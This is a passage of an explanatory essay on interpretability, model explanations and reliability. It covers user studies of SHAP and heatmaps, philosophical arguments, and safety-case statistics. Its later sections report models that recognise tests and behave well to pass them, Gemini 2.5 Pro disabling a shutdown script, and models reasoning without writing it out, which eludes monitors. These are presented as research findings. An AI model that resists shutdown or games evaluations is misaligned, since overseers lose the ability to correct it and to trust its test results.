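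One participant with a scrambled SHAP chart reasoned that a married, white, college-educated person with a full-time private-sector job would naturally have a high income. This reasoning is sensible, but someone could find equally sensible reasons for almost any ranking of the inputs. The participant used domain knowledge, which should help expose a wrong explanation, to justify one. An engineer could reduce this risk by writing down the expected ranking before looking at the chart.

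Only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and more than half did not understand them at all. Participants who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP. Participants with more machine learning experience also read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

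*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a study with 1,150 participants, found that people were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions when given uninformative explanations than when given none.

### Judging whether a model is fit for use

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's predicted labels and heatmaps from one of three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, depending on the heatmap method, and 1 or 2 for a model trained on data with some mislabelled pictures. Participants rejected the second model mainly because its predicted labels were wrong.

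For a model that relied on the background, the median was 2 or 3. Most participants said the heatmap did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. They seem to have noticed the unexpected highlighting without being sure it mattered.

Relying on labels misses the faults for which engineers most need explanations, because a model with a spurious correlation can label every test picture correctly. The strategy is reasonable when anyone can see that a dog's breed is mislabeled. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that people might behave differently on tasks they know nothing about. This caution is relevant to engineering because an engineer usually can't tell from a vibration plot whether the label is right.

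The 2022 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues with planted artefacts offers a hint about the cost of telling reviewers what to look for. These are the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely recommend":

| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
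| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group given both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. That group also rated the sound model a point lower than the group given concept scores and no warning, so the gap between the two models' ratings was the same in both groups. The warning may have made people more suspicious of both models without helping them tell the two apart, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether it did.

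Software developers did no better in a small recent study. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) asked 14 computer science students and seven professionals to check a model of Californian house prices using SHAP and LIME. Weber had altered the income figures for a quarter of the more expensive houses and swapped the names of the inputs for longitude and number of households. Two participants found one of the faults with SHAP, and one found a fault with LIME. Overall, participants were highly confident in the model.

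Weber suspects that such tools mainly help experienced users confirm what they already suspect, which would fit the 2022 experiment.

### What practitioners want

These experiments gave people one model and one kind of chart. At work, engineers often don't know whether the model is the problem. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, in fields including banking, healthcare and manufacturing. They found that once a model is in service, people need to understand the whole system around it.

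One interviewee described trying to trace an error and then hearing from a data scientist that the model should run with the same settings as last time. The interviewee called this a data engineering bug and said the hard part was "figuring out which side has the problem". A SHAP chart could describe such a model accurately without revealing that it had the wrong settings. Other interviewees had to check whether the incoming data had changed, which could take days. Many also needed to compare a new version of a model with the old one but had no standard tools for doing so.

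Practitioners also wanted explanations they could act on. An interviewee who worked on oil pumps said that stopping a pump costs money and that a manager will ask why it was stopped. If the model shows which factor made the pump fail, engineers can justify the stop and try to prevent a recurrence. SHAP and LIME may not meet this need. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory work, concludes that operators can rarely act on the output of these methods. It gives the example of a dashboard that estimates workers' fatigue from sensors but doesn't show a supervisor what to change.

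Hong and colleagues use the term "model breakers" for people who test a model against their knowledge of its subject, such as doctors and business analysts. They help choose the inputs, suggest cases the model must get right and decide which mistakes would be catastrophic. Explanations gave them something to discuss with the model's builders. However, several interviewees struggled to present explanations to colleagues outside data science, and one found that LIME gave very different results each time it ran.

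The researchers recruited interviewees through acquaintances and referrals, and interviews can show what people want and believe but not how many faults they catch. More recent interviews, in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), suggest that much debugging is still manual. One practitioner had written scripts that record the details of every failure in a table.

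### Over-reliance among experts

People can rely too much on a model with or without an explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on two kinds of error: following incorrect advice, and missing problems that the automated system did not flag. The second is a particular risk for a pump engineer whose warning model has given no warning.

Expertise offers only partial protection against incorrect AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately incorrect AI suggestions. These suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

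Explanations do not reliably stop people from trusting a faulty model. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure were 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they used a biased model with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. That figure combines the effects of the model and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations added to the harm. The problem also arises outside experiments. The developers of a healthcare model report in *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) that in 2025 they saw clinicians trust its predictions unconditionally, including some that the developers knew were wrong.

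### When explanations help

Few experiments, even among recent ones, test whether explanations help working engineers, operators or clinicians catch errors. Truss and colleagues point to one study, by Senoner and colleagues, that tested explanations on experts doing real-world tasks. Heatmaps improved the experts' performance at detecting manufacturing defects and at a medical imaging task.

One likely reason is that an experienced inspector knows what a defect looks like and can check a spot marked on a heatmap more easily than the whole product. This would fit a finding summarised in *Trusting the Tool* that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. By contrast, checking a diagnosis of respiratory failure probably takes nearly as much work as making one.

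*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on a model if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, the harm from the visible formula disappeared when people wrote down their own estimates first.

Another approach is to let people experiment with the model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants edited hotel reviews to make a model less confident in its judgement of whether each review was genuine or fake. This is a demanding test, because someone with a plausible but wrong idea of how the model works will make edits that fail. Seeing the weight of each word helped participants when the model was simple. For the more complex BERT, popular explanations of single predictions did not help, but word weights from a simple model trained to imitate BERT did.

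A fault in the model is harder to check than a defect in a product, which an inspector can see. An engineer can't tell from one heatmap of a vibration recording whether the network recognises wear or a particular bearing. The engineer could write down which frequencies a worn bearing should produce, compare them with the explanation and, if they don't match, test the network on a bearing that wasn't in its training data. None of these experiments tried that whole procedure with engineers.

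## Is interpretability necessary or sufficient for reliability?

People often miss a model's faults even when they have an explanation, and engineers find some faults without one, so it is unclear how much reliability depends on interpretability. The necessity claim is that nobody can establish that a model is reliable without understanding it. The sufficiency claim is that someone who understood a model well enough could guarantee its reliability. Both claims are about what engineers can know, since a model that warns of pump breakdowns catches a certain share of them whether or not anybody understands how.

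### An argument for necessity

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, compares neural networks with established scientific models. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To call a model reliable, people need an estimate of its future errors.
2. Every such estimate rests on assumptions that data alone cannot justify.
3. People can judge those assumptions only if they can identify and review them.
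4. The less interpretable a model is, the harder this becomes.
5. Lower interpretability therefore makes any estimate of reliability less credible.

The second step depends on a distinction between two kinds of error. Statistical errors follow a known distribution, like the random noise of a well-studied sensor, and standard formulas can handle them. Systematic errors are all the others, including those from a miscalibrated sensor, an unbalanced training set or a model of the wrong form. Nobody can estimate these without making further assumptions about the world.

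A small example shows why more data doesn't remove the problem. Take three readings that lie exactly on the line y = x, namely (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The formula

y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

passes through all three whatever the value of c, because the extra term is zero at each of them. At x = 4 it gives y = 4 + 6c. The prediction is 4 if c is 0 and 10 if c is 1, and an engineer who wanted any other answer could choose c to produce it. A fourth reading would settle the value at 4 and leave the same freedom at 5. Most people would choose the straight line, and sensibly so, but nothing in the readings requires it.

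Scorzato finds such assumptions behind all the usual ways of estimating a neural network's errors. The network's own confidence score is a poor guide because it tends to become more overconfident as inputs get less like the training data. Bayesian methods start from assumptions about which parameter values are plausible and revise them as data come in. With enough data the starting assumptions stop mattering, but the theorems behind this don't apply when a model has as many parameters as examples, and large networks often have far more. Engineers can train a second network to flag the first one's doubtful answers, but then they have to establish that both networks are reliable. Accuracy on a test set predicts future accuracy only if future data resemble the test data.

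Scorzato examines how established sciences cope with the same difficulty. A physics simulation may run through millions of operations that nobody could follow, but they all derive from a few equations that physicists can read, test in other settings and compare with the best rivals. Nobody has found a comparably short list of assumptions for a neural network. Its answers may depend on the starting values of its parameters and on details of its training. Researchers can't tell which of these matter, so Scorzato counts them all as assumptions, which means a large network has billions.

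Scorzato uses interpretability to mean the simplicity of a model's assumptions, which is narrower than the usual sense. Scorzato considers it unreasonable to demand an understanding of every step, since much of modern science would fail that standard. A heatmap does not reduce the number of assumptions, so even if the argument is right, it does not directly support most of the methods engineers use to interpret models. It favours models with a few measurable inputs, which is why Scorzato places logistic regression and random forests somewhere between neural networks and established science.

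The conclusion is also a matter of degree, and it has an exception. Engineers don't need to assess a model's reliability if someone checks each output independently, as when a laboratory tests the drugs a model proposes. Scorzato includes predictive maintenance among the examples, which seems only partly right for the pump. A mechanic inspects the pump after every warning, but nobody checks it when the model gives no warning. Scorzato also says that a model needs assessing when it is crucial to know how many cases it misses.

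### Trust based on a track record

Critics of the necessity claim mostly reject the third step. They think people can have good reason to trust a process whose assumptions they cannot review.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, defend this view for computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is a position in the theory of knowledge. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Most people trust their eyesight on these grounds. For a simulation, Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence:

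- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match observations
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive changes in the model's details
- the history of successes and failures with such simulations
- expert knowledge

Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the approach from simulations to algorithms in general. Advocates of transparency justify trust in an algorithm by what they can show about its inner workings, whereas Durán looks for justification outside it.

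The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of how it works. They do so because patients benefit. Plausible explanations have also led doctors astray. Irregular heartbeats are dangerous after a heart attack, so giving patients drugs that suppress them seemed an obvious way to save lives. A trial in the late 1980s found that patients who took the drugs were more likely to die than those who did not. London concluded that when knowledge of causes is this patchy, verifying a medical AI system's accuracy can matter more than explaining its results.

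Maya Krishnan, also a philosopher, went further in 2020 and questioned whether interpretability is a clear enough idea to demand. People want it for other ends, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, and Krishnan argued that they can often pursue those ends directly. For example, someone can check whether a lending model discriminates by comparing its decisions across groups and examining its training data. Likewise, an engineer who asks for an explanation of a pump model should be able to say what they would learn from it that they couldn't learn more easily from a test.

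### Use outside the tested conditions

Scorzato and the reliabilists disagree less than they appear to, at least about simulations. Nobody can follow a simulation's steps, but experts can still review its assumptions because somebody wrote down its equations. With a neural network, they can neither follow the steps nor review the assumptions, and this weakens two of Durán and Formanek's four sources. Expert knowledge is less useful when experts can't see the assumptions. Past successes with other networks also count for less, because developers retrain a network for each new application and it may learn something different each time. Scorzato adds that the published record overstates success, since researchers are more likely to publish their successes.

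London's comparison with drug trials supports a more demanding test than most models get. A trial gives a drug to some patients and withholds it from others, so it measures the effects of using the drug. A test set measures only how well a model predicts events that happened without it. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project passed the second kind of test because intensive care had protected the asthma patients. A trial in which hospitals admitted patients or sent them home on the model's advice would have exposed the rule, so in principle nobody needed to read it. But the trial would have exposed it through patients' deaths, whereas reading it put nobody at risk.

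The most serious reply to the critics is that a record of success only covers conditions similar to those tested, and someone has to judge which new conditions count as similar. Drug trials report the patients' ages, doses and other illnesses, and doctors have some idea which differences matter. Scorzato similarly points out that scientists usually state where an established model applies in terms of quantities they can measure, so its users can decline to apply it elsewhere. Nobody can state such limits for a neural network without knowing which features it relies on. The bearing networks that Vieira and colleagues studied worked perfectly when the load changed but performed close to chance when the bearing changed. An engineer with results only from the original bearings could not have predicted this.

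A reliabilist can answer that the engineer should have tested new bearings, and that this is how the fault came to light. That's true, but there will always be another untested change, such as a different lubricant or a colder winter. An explanation can help the engineer decide which change to test next. Understanding can also justify use in untested conditions. Engineers rely on the conservation of mass in a new pipe because they have good reason to think it holds in all pipes. Even this kind of justification has limits, as Scorzato points out, since Newton's laws passed every test for over two centuries before physicists found conditions in which they fail.

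Rare but serious errors also make it difficult to rely on a track record, as the philosopher Paul Humphreys has argued. A face-recognition system used by the police might identify the right suspect almost every time but once identify an innocent person. That mistake would hardly change the system's average accuracy, but it might reasonably end people's trust in the system. Engineers can partly deal with this by counting serious failures separately, but a record of very rare failures takes a very long time to build up.

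Interpretability is not always necessary for reliability. A track record can establish reliability where conditions stay much the same and the mistakes made along the way are tolerable. Elsewhere, engineers need another reason for confidence, which can come from understanding the model or from an independent safeguard. For example, a relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure protects the plant from excess pressure whatever the model does.

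### What a guarantee would require

Suppose a controller has a single rule: shut off the steam heating a tank when the temperature sensor reads above 90 degrees. Anyone can read the rule, and it describes the controller's behaviour exactly. If the sensor sticks at 70, the controller follows the rule and leaves the steam on, even as the tank reaches 110 degrees.

For an explanation to guarantee reliability, at least six things would have to hold:

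| What must hold | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful to the model | Some heatmaps barely change when researchers randomise the network's weights |
| The explanation is complete | The fault is in a part of the model that the explanation leaves out |
| The reader recognises every fault | Data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues identified 2.5 of six problems on average |
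| Repairs add no new faults | Suppressing one feature in a language model often changes several behaviours |
| Conditions of use stay within those examined | A mechanic fits a new bearing |
| The rest of the system works | The temperature sensor sticks |

The valve rule meets the first two requirements perfectly, which no explanation of a large neural network does, but the system still fails the last one. It can also fail the remaining requirements. If the plant switches to a solvent that boils at 80 degrees, the threshold will be wrong even though the rule is just as readable.

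Even a single rule is hard to repair. Suppose the engineers add a second sensor and close the valve when the average of the two readings exceeds 90. If one sensor is stuck at 70, the valve closes only when the true temperature exceeds 110. Using the higher reading instead fixes that problem, but a sensor stuck at 95 would then keep the valve shut and stop production unnecessarily. A readable rule has the advantage that an engineer can work all this out on paper before touching the plant. But the engineer has to think of stuck sensors first, and reading the rule won't reveal that possibility.

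Complete knowledge of a model's assumptions is also of limited use. Scorzato points out that it doesn't reveal how the model's output would change for every change of input, just as a chess player can know all the rules and still lose to a move they didn't foresee. Working out all those changes could take unlimited computing power. This is as true of most modern scientific models as it is of neural networks.

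All six requirements are also less likely to hold than any one of them. If each had a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold only 74% of the time. At 99% each, all six would hold 94% of the time. These probabilities are invented, and the requirements wouldn't really be independent. If a requirement doesn't hold, the system may still work, but the explanation no longer rules out failure.

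Philosophers who defend track records also deny that interpretability is sufficient. In a paper on medical AI, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Durán and Karin Jongsma accept that transparency can help build trust in an algorithm, but deny that it gives sufficient reason for that trust.

### Proving that a fault is absent

Researchers disagree about how close explanations could come to guaranteeing the reliability of advanced AI models, though nobody seriously claims that today's explanations do so. Two well-known researchers took opposite sides in the spring of 2025.

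In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that developers can't rule out dangerous behaviour in systems they don't understand. External tests are a weak check on deception in particular, because a deceptive model would try to pass them. Amodei compared such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. He also argued that better interpretability could let developers set bounds on a model's possible errors, which would allow safety-critical uses that are now ruled out.

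Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan for AI models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, and he bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Detecting most problems falls short of making interpretability sufficient for reliability, and Amodei notes in a footnote to his essay that interpretability is not the only tool for reducing risk.

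A month later Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that without a breakthrough, neither interpretability nor testing from outside would give high reliability for systems far more capable than people. Nanda had once believed interpretability could, but now doubted it partly because the tools miss things and researchers have no known correct answers to check their interpretations against. Networks also seem to contain a great many special cases and partly learned heuristics alongside some tidy structure, and a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them. Nanda was unsure how much of this argument would still hold if AI systems took over the research.

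Proving that a fault is absent is the hardest problem on the list. One confirmed example is enough to show that a model has a fault, but to show that it has none, engineers must rule faults out everywhere, including in the parts of the model they haven't understood.

According to Amodei, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and believed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The features found would then cover at most about 3% of the concepts. If a harmful tendency corresponded to one concept, and the features found were a random sample, there would be a 97% chance that the tendency was not among them.

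Even if researchers understood 99% of a model, and it had ten faults scattered at random, the chance that at least one lay in the remaining 1% would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Both calculations are optimistic, because they assume that researchers recognise every fault in the part they have examined.

In an interview on the race to read AI minds, recorded that July, Nanda saw no "realistic world" in which researchers understood models well enough to give robust guarantees. The host, Rob Wiblin, describes a more modest goal in his introduction. Picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through, provided other techniques fill the gaps. At any one moment, such a tool would have a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance of catching a given concept. Watching for longer would raise this towards 90%, but no further if the tool always missed the same tenth of the concepts.

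### Replies to Nanda

One reply is that engineers who understood 99.9% of a model could run that part and discard the rest, along with anything hidden in it, so they wouldn't need to prove anything about the part they don't understand. The idea is clever but a long way from practical. By one researcher's estimate in 2025, the best explanations accounted for only 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain. Nanda also doubted that the part engineers kept would be safe, since many pieces that each make sense could combine to produce something harmful.

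A stronger reply is that companies put much more effort into making a model's answers look friendly than into how its activations look. Activations may therefore be more informative, relative to answers, in commercial models than in the research models on which people usually compare the two.

Nanda had also suggested that bad behaviour was easier to catch by reading a model's written reasoning than by using interpretability. That method is becoming less effective. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, tools that read activations become more valuable even if they don't improve.

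Perhaps the best evidence for the optimists is a case that Nanda's own team describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

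Subtracting the direction might have caused the bad behaviour rather than revealed it, if the direction contained something related to that behaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues consider this possibility and don't think it happened. If they are right, the ordinary tests had supported a false conclusion, and access to the model's internals corrected it. The correction required little understanding of those internals. It also didn't establish 8% as the true rate in normal use, because the researchers had only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested.

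### The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

*A Pragmatic Vision* also announced that the DeepMind team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would now judge its work by whether it helped with specific tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The team's answer to whether this was giving up began "Maybe?". It agreed that it had given up on full reverse-engineering, but thought the new approach was more likely to make advanced AI go well.

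The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations, but later found that it could not tell how useful a better score was. Tests on specific tasks were more informative. For example, the researchers had predicted that a classifier built from an autoencoder's readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but it generally didn't. This weakens the argument that interpretability is the remedy for untested conditions, because a classifier can use readable features and still not be robust.

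In another case, the team didn't need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and had been warned that the computer would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or comply. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time. This result is stronger evidence than the written reasoning, which can mislead, as Anthropic's investigators found in 2026. In later work by another group, some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

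Nanda, Engels and colleagues no longer believe that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous than methods that don't. Both kinds can mislead, and rigour comes from trying to falsify hypotheses and combining several sources of evidence. They still find looking inside useful, especially for suggesting explanations nobody would have thought of.

Some researchers think the team gave up too early. One commenter on the post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be used, and worried that demanding results within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers always compare interpretability with simpler methods on a task score, the work that survives will be whatever scored higher, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model better.

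The complaint is partly justified for science, but less so for reliability. An engineer wants to find faults and has no reason to prefer a deep method that finds fewer. The main danger is a badly chosen task. *A Pragmatic Vision* gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie. It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss lies that came without them.

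Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey writes that its interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. The team has found full understanding hard to reach. Some of its tools already help monitor models in use, but it does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. 2027 is a few weeks away and the tools are well short of the scan Amodei had in mind, although the five to ten years of the longer bet have barely begun.

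### How much an explanation adds

Interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. Explanations are evidence about a model, and their value depends on what other evidence is available.

If a set of tests catches 80 of 100 faulty models, a review that catches the same 80 adds nothing. Another kind of review might catch only 30, but if 15 of those are among the 20 that the tests missed, the tests and this review together catch 95. An engineer who already has the tests should choose the second review, even though it catches far fewer faulty models on its own.

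It is hard to generalize about the value of explanations because it depends on how fully a system can be tested. Scorzato mentions software that reads printed characters in a limited choice of fonts. Its developers can test nearly every input it will receive, so an explanation adds little. The pneumonia model was at the other extreme, because the only conclusive test was one that nobody should run.

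Anthropic's natural language autoencoders fall somewhere in between. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Behavioural tests struggle to reveal this, since a model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested. The tool sometimes invents details, so its descriptions were much more useful once other methods had confirmed them.

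Developers can also make this evidence useless by using it carelessly. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, which is useful only if nobody trains on it. A company that trained a model until its activations looked harmless might get a harmless model or one whose activations merely looked that way, and it could no longer use its interpretability tools to tell which. Amodei would therefore be very hesitant to train production models directly on their output. He also warns against consulting the tools too often to adjust a single training run, because each adjustment makes them slightly less independent of the training they are supposed to check.

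## Explanations as evidence in a safety case

Engineers who want approval for a system that could hurt people, such as a reactor's shutdown software, usually have to combine several kinds of evidence, often in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. European engineers have used safety cases for decades, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). A common format divides one top claim into smaller claims until evidence directly supports each one.

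For the pump's warning model, the top claim might be that the plant can safely rely on the model's warnings. The smaller claims supporting it could be that the model catches at least 90% of breakdowns, that the tests covered the conditions in the plant, and that staff act on every warning. Test results are the natural evidence for the 90% claim, while explanations are more useful for the claim about test conditions. How much of each kind of evidence the engineers need depends on how low a failure rate they must demonstrate.

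### How much testing a failure rate requires

Suppose a system runs for n hours without a failure. If it fails at a constant rate λ, the probability of such a run is exp(−λn). Engineers find the rate at which this probability is only 5%:

exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. After 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the bound is 0.003 per hour, or one failure every 333 hours, so even a test of this length supports only a modest reliability claim. A single failure during the test would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

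One requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one unit or 34 years on 10,000 units. The requirement is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years at that rate, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

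Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what someone with no other knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. To show an even chance of surviving a billion hours, an engineer would have to test the program for a billion hours without a failure. If the engineer can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to claim an even chance of surviving a million, they must more or less believe that claim before the test begins.

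In the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considered a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. A single unit that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. This figure is larger mainly because the requirement is ten times stricter per hour than the one above. Both papers concluded that testing cannot establish such low failure rates for software. The international standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges the difficulty, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, although it highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems.

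Systems that receive inputs infrequently are easier to test, because engineers can supply the inputs much faster than they would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 1.3. A pump model could also receive only one input a day. But each test needs a known right answer, so the 1.3 years of testing would require more than 400 million labelled recordings.

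Most learned models have more modest targets. To show with 95% confidence that the warning model misses no more than 10% of breakdowns, engineers need to see it catch 29 in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If each pump breaks down once every 10,000 hours on average, 29 breakdowns would take about 33 years on one pump or a year on 33 pumps, which a large company could manage. A limit of 1% would require 299 breakdowns in a row and take about ten times as long.

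All these calculations assume that the test conditions represent the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

### Where explanations fit

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient on a ventilator will be ready to breathe without it within the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and if they wait too long, the patient risks pneumonia. A neural network had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression. The team chose the network and wants the safety case to record why the developers accepted a model that is harder to interpret.

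Explanations can help the team find hazards. Clinicians can review a ranking of the inputs by their influence on a prediction and judge whether the model relies on medically sensible signs, as the doctors did with the asthma rule. Jia and colleagues also suggest finding the smallest change to a patient's data that would reverse the prediction. If a tiny change is enough, the model is fragile. The size of the change serves as a robustness score in the safety case, but it measures a distance between inputs and can't be converted into failures per hour.

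Explanations can also help justify the choice of test data. If the pump model relies on high-frequency vibration, the tests should vary whatever affects high-frequency vibration, such as the make of bearing and how the sensor is mounted. Jia and colleagues recommend identifying the training examples that contributed most to the errors a model has made. This can reveal a group of patients that the data represent poorly, a common problem when a model moves to a new hospital. The developers can then test on more patients from that group or exclude the group from the approved use.

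The same method can guide repairs. Jia and colleagues weren't sure whether to train on patients who had needed the breathing tube put back within 48 hours, since doctors might have removed it too early. They trained one network with these patients and one without them. Overall accuracy hardly differed, but the predictions for some individuals did. In one case, the network trained without these patients correctly predicted that the person still needed the ventilator, while the other predicted that the person was ready to come off it. The researchers then used influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted for slightly more, to find the examples responsible for the difference. One patient is weak evidence for a decision about a whole group, but the comparison revealed a possible hazard that was not visible in the accuracy figures.

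Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, and that only a long run without failures can provide strong assurance that it hasn't. Retraining a neural network can change any of its predictions, so testing done before the repair is much weaker evidence about the repaired model. Jia and colleagues add that the developers must produce new explanations, because the old ones describe a model no longer in use.

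Explanations are also useful after an accident. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance from the University of York, distinguishes projects that must be able to explain accidents for legal reasons from those in which no accident is acceptable and predicting the model's behaviour matters more. An inquiry can also show which claim in the safety case was false. In Anthropic's hacking incidents, for example, one false claim was that the test environments had no internet access.

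Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable for assuring safety but not sufficient. They see no role for these methods in showing that developers have built the software correctly or that it gives the same answer each time. A safety case is also possible without explanations. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for a pedestrian-detecting emergency brake whose learned models do not explain their outputs.

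### Why explanations rarely yield a failure rate

Suppose an explanation reveals that a pump model recognises individual bearings. The engineers want to know how often this fault will lead to a missed breakdown. They need the rate of breakdowns, the share that involve unfamiliar bearings, and the share of those that the model misses. With invented figures, this gives

0.0001 per hour × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.000012 per hour,

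or one missed breakdown every 83,000 hours. The explanation told the engineers which quantities to measure but supplied none of them. The first two come from maintenance records and the third from tests. The result also covers only this fault, and the total failure rate includes every fault that nobody has found. It is therefore unsurprising that, as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) observes, existing arguments for numerical safety targets rely mainly on statistical testing.

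Explanations could instead supply some of the initial confidence that Littlewood and Strigini's engineer lacked, but the gap is large. After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 3 million times the aircraft requirement. The clean review in an earlier example lowered the probability of a fault only from 10% to 4%, a factor of 2.5.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about other indirect evidence, such as a developer's good record. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the engineer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance is only about 92%. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but they found no dramatic improvement.

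There is more reason to include explanations in a safety case when faults are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Testing will almost never find a particular fault of this kind, but someone who examines how the system works might find it before it causes an error. For neural networks this is still mostly a hope, since tools such as sparse autoencoders tend to miss rare features. If the tools improve, they could help engineers remove faults that testing misses, even if nobody could say how much the failure rate had fallen.

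### When two checks miss the same faults

Suppose testing misses 10% of serious faults and a review of explanations misses 20%. It is tempting to multiply these figures and claim that only 2% of faults get past both. This is correct if the checks are independent, meaning that the review is just as good at finding the faults that testing missed as it is at finding the rest. But if the review misses 80% of the faults that testing missed, 8% get past both. Out of 1,000 serious faults:

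| | Independent checks | Checks with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by testing | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by the review | 200 | 200 |
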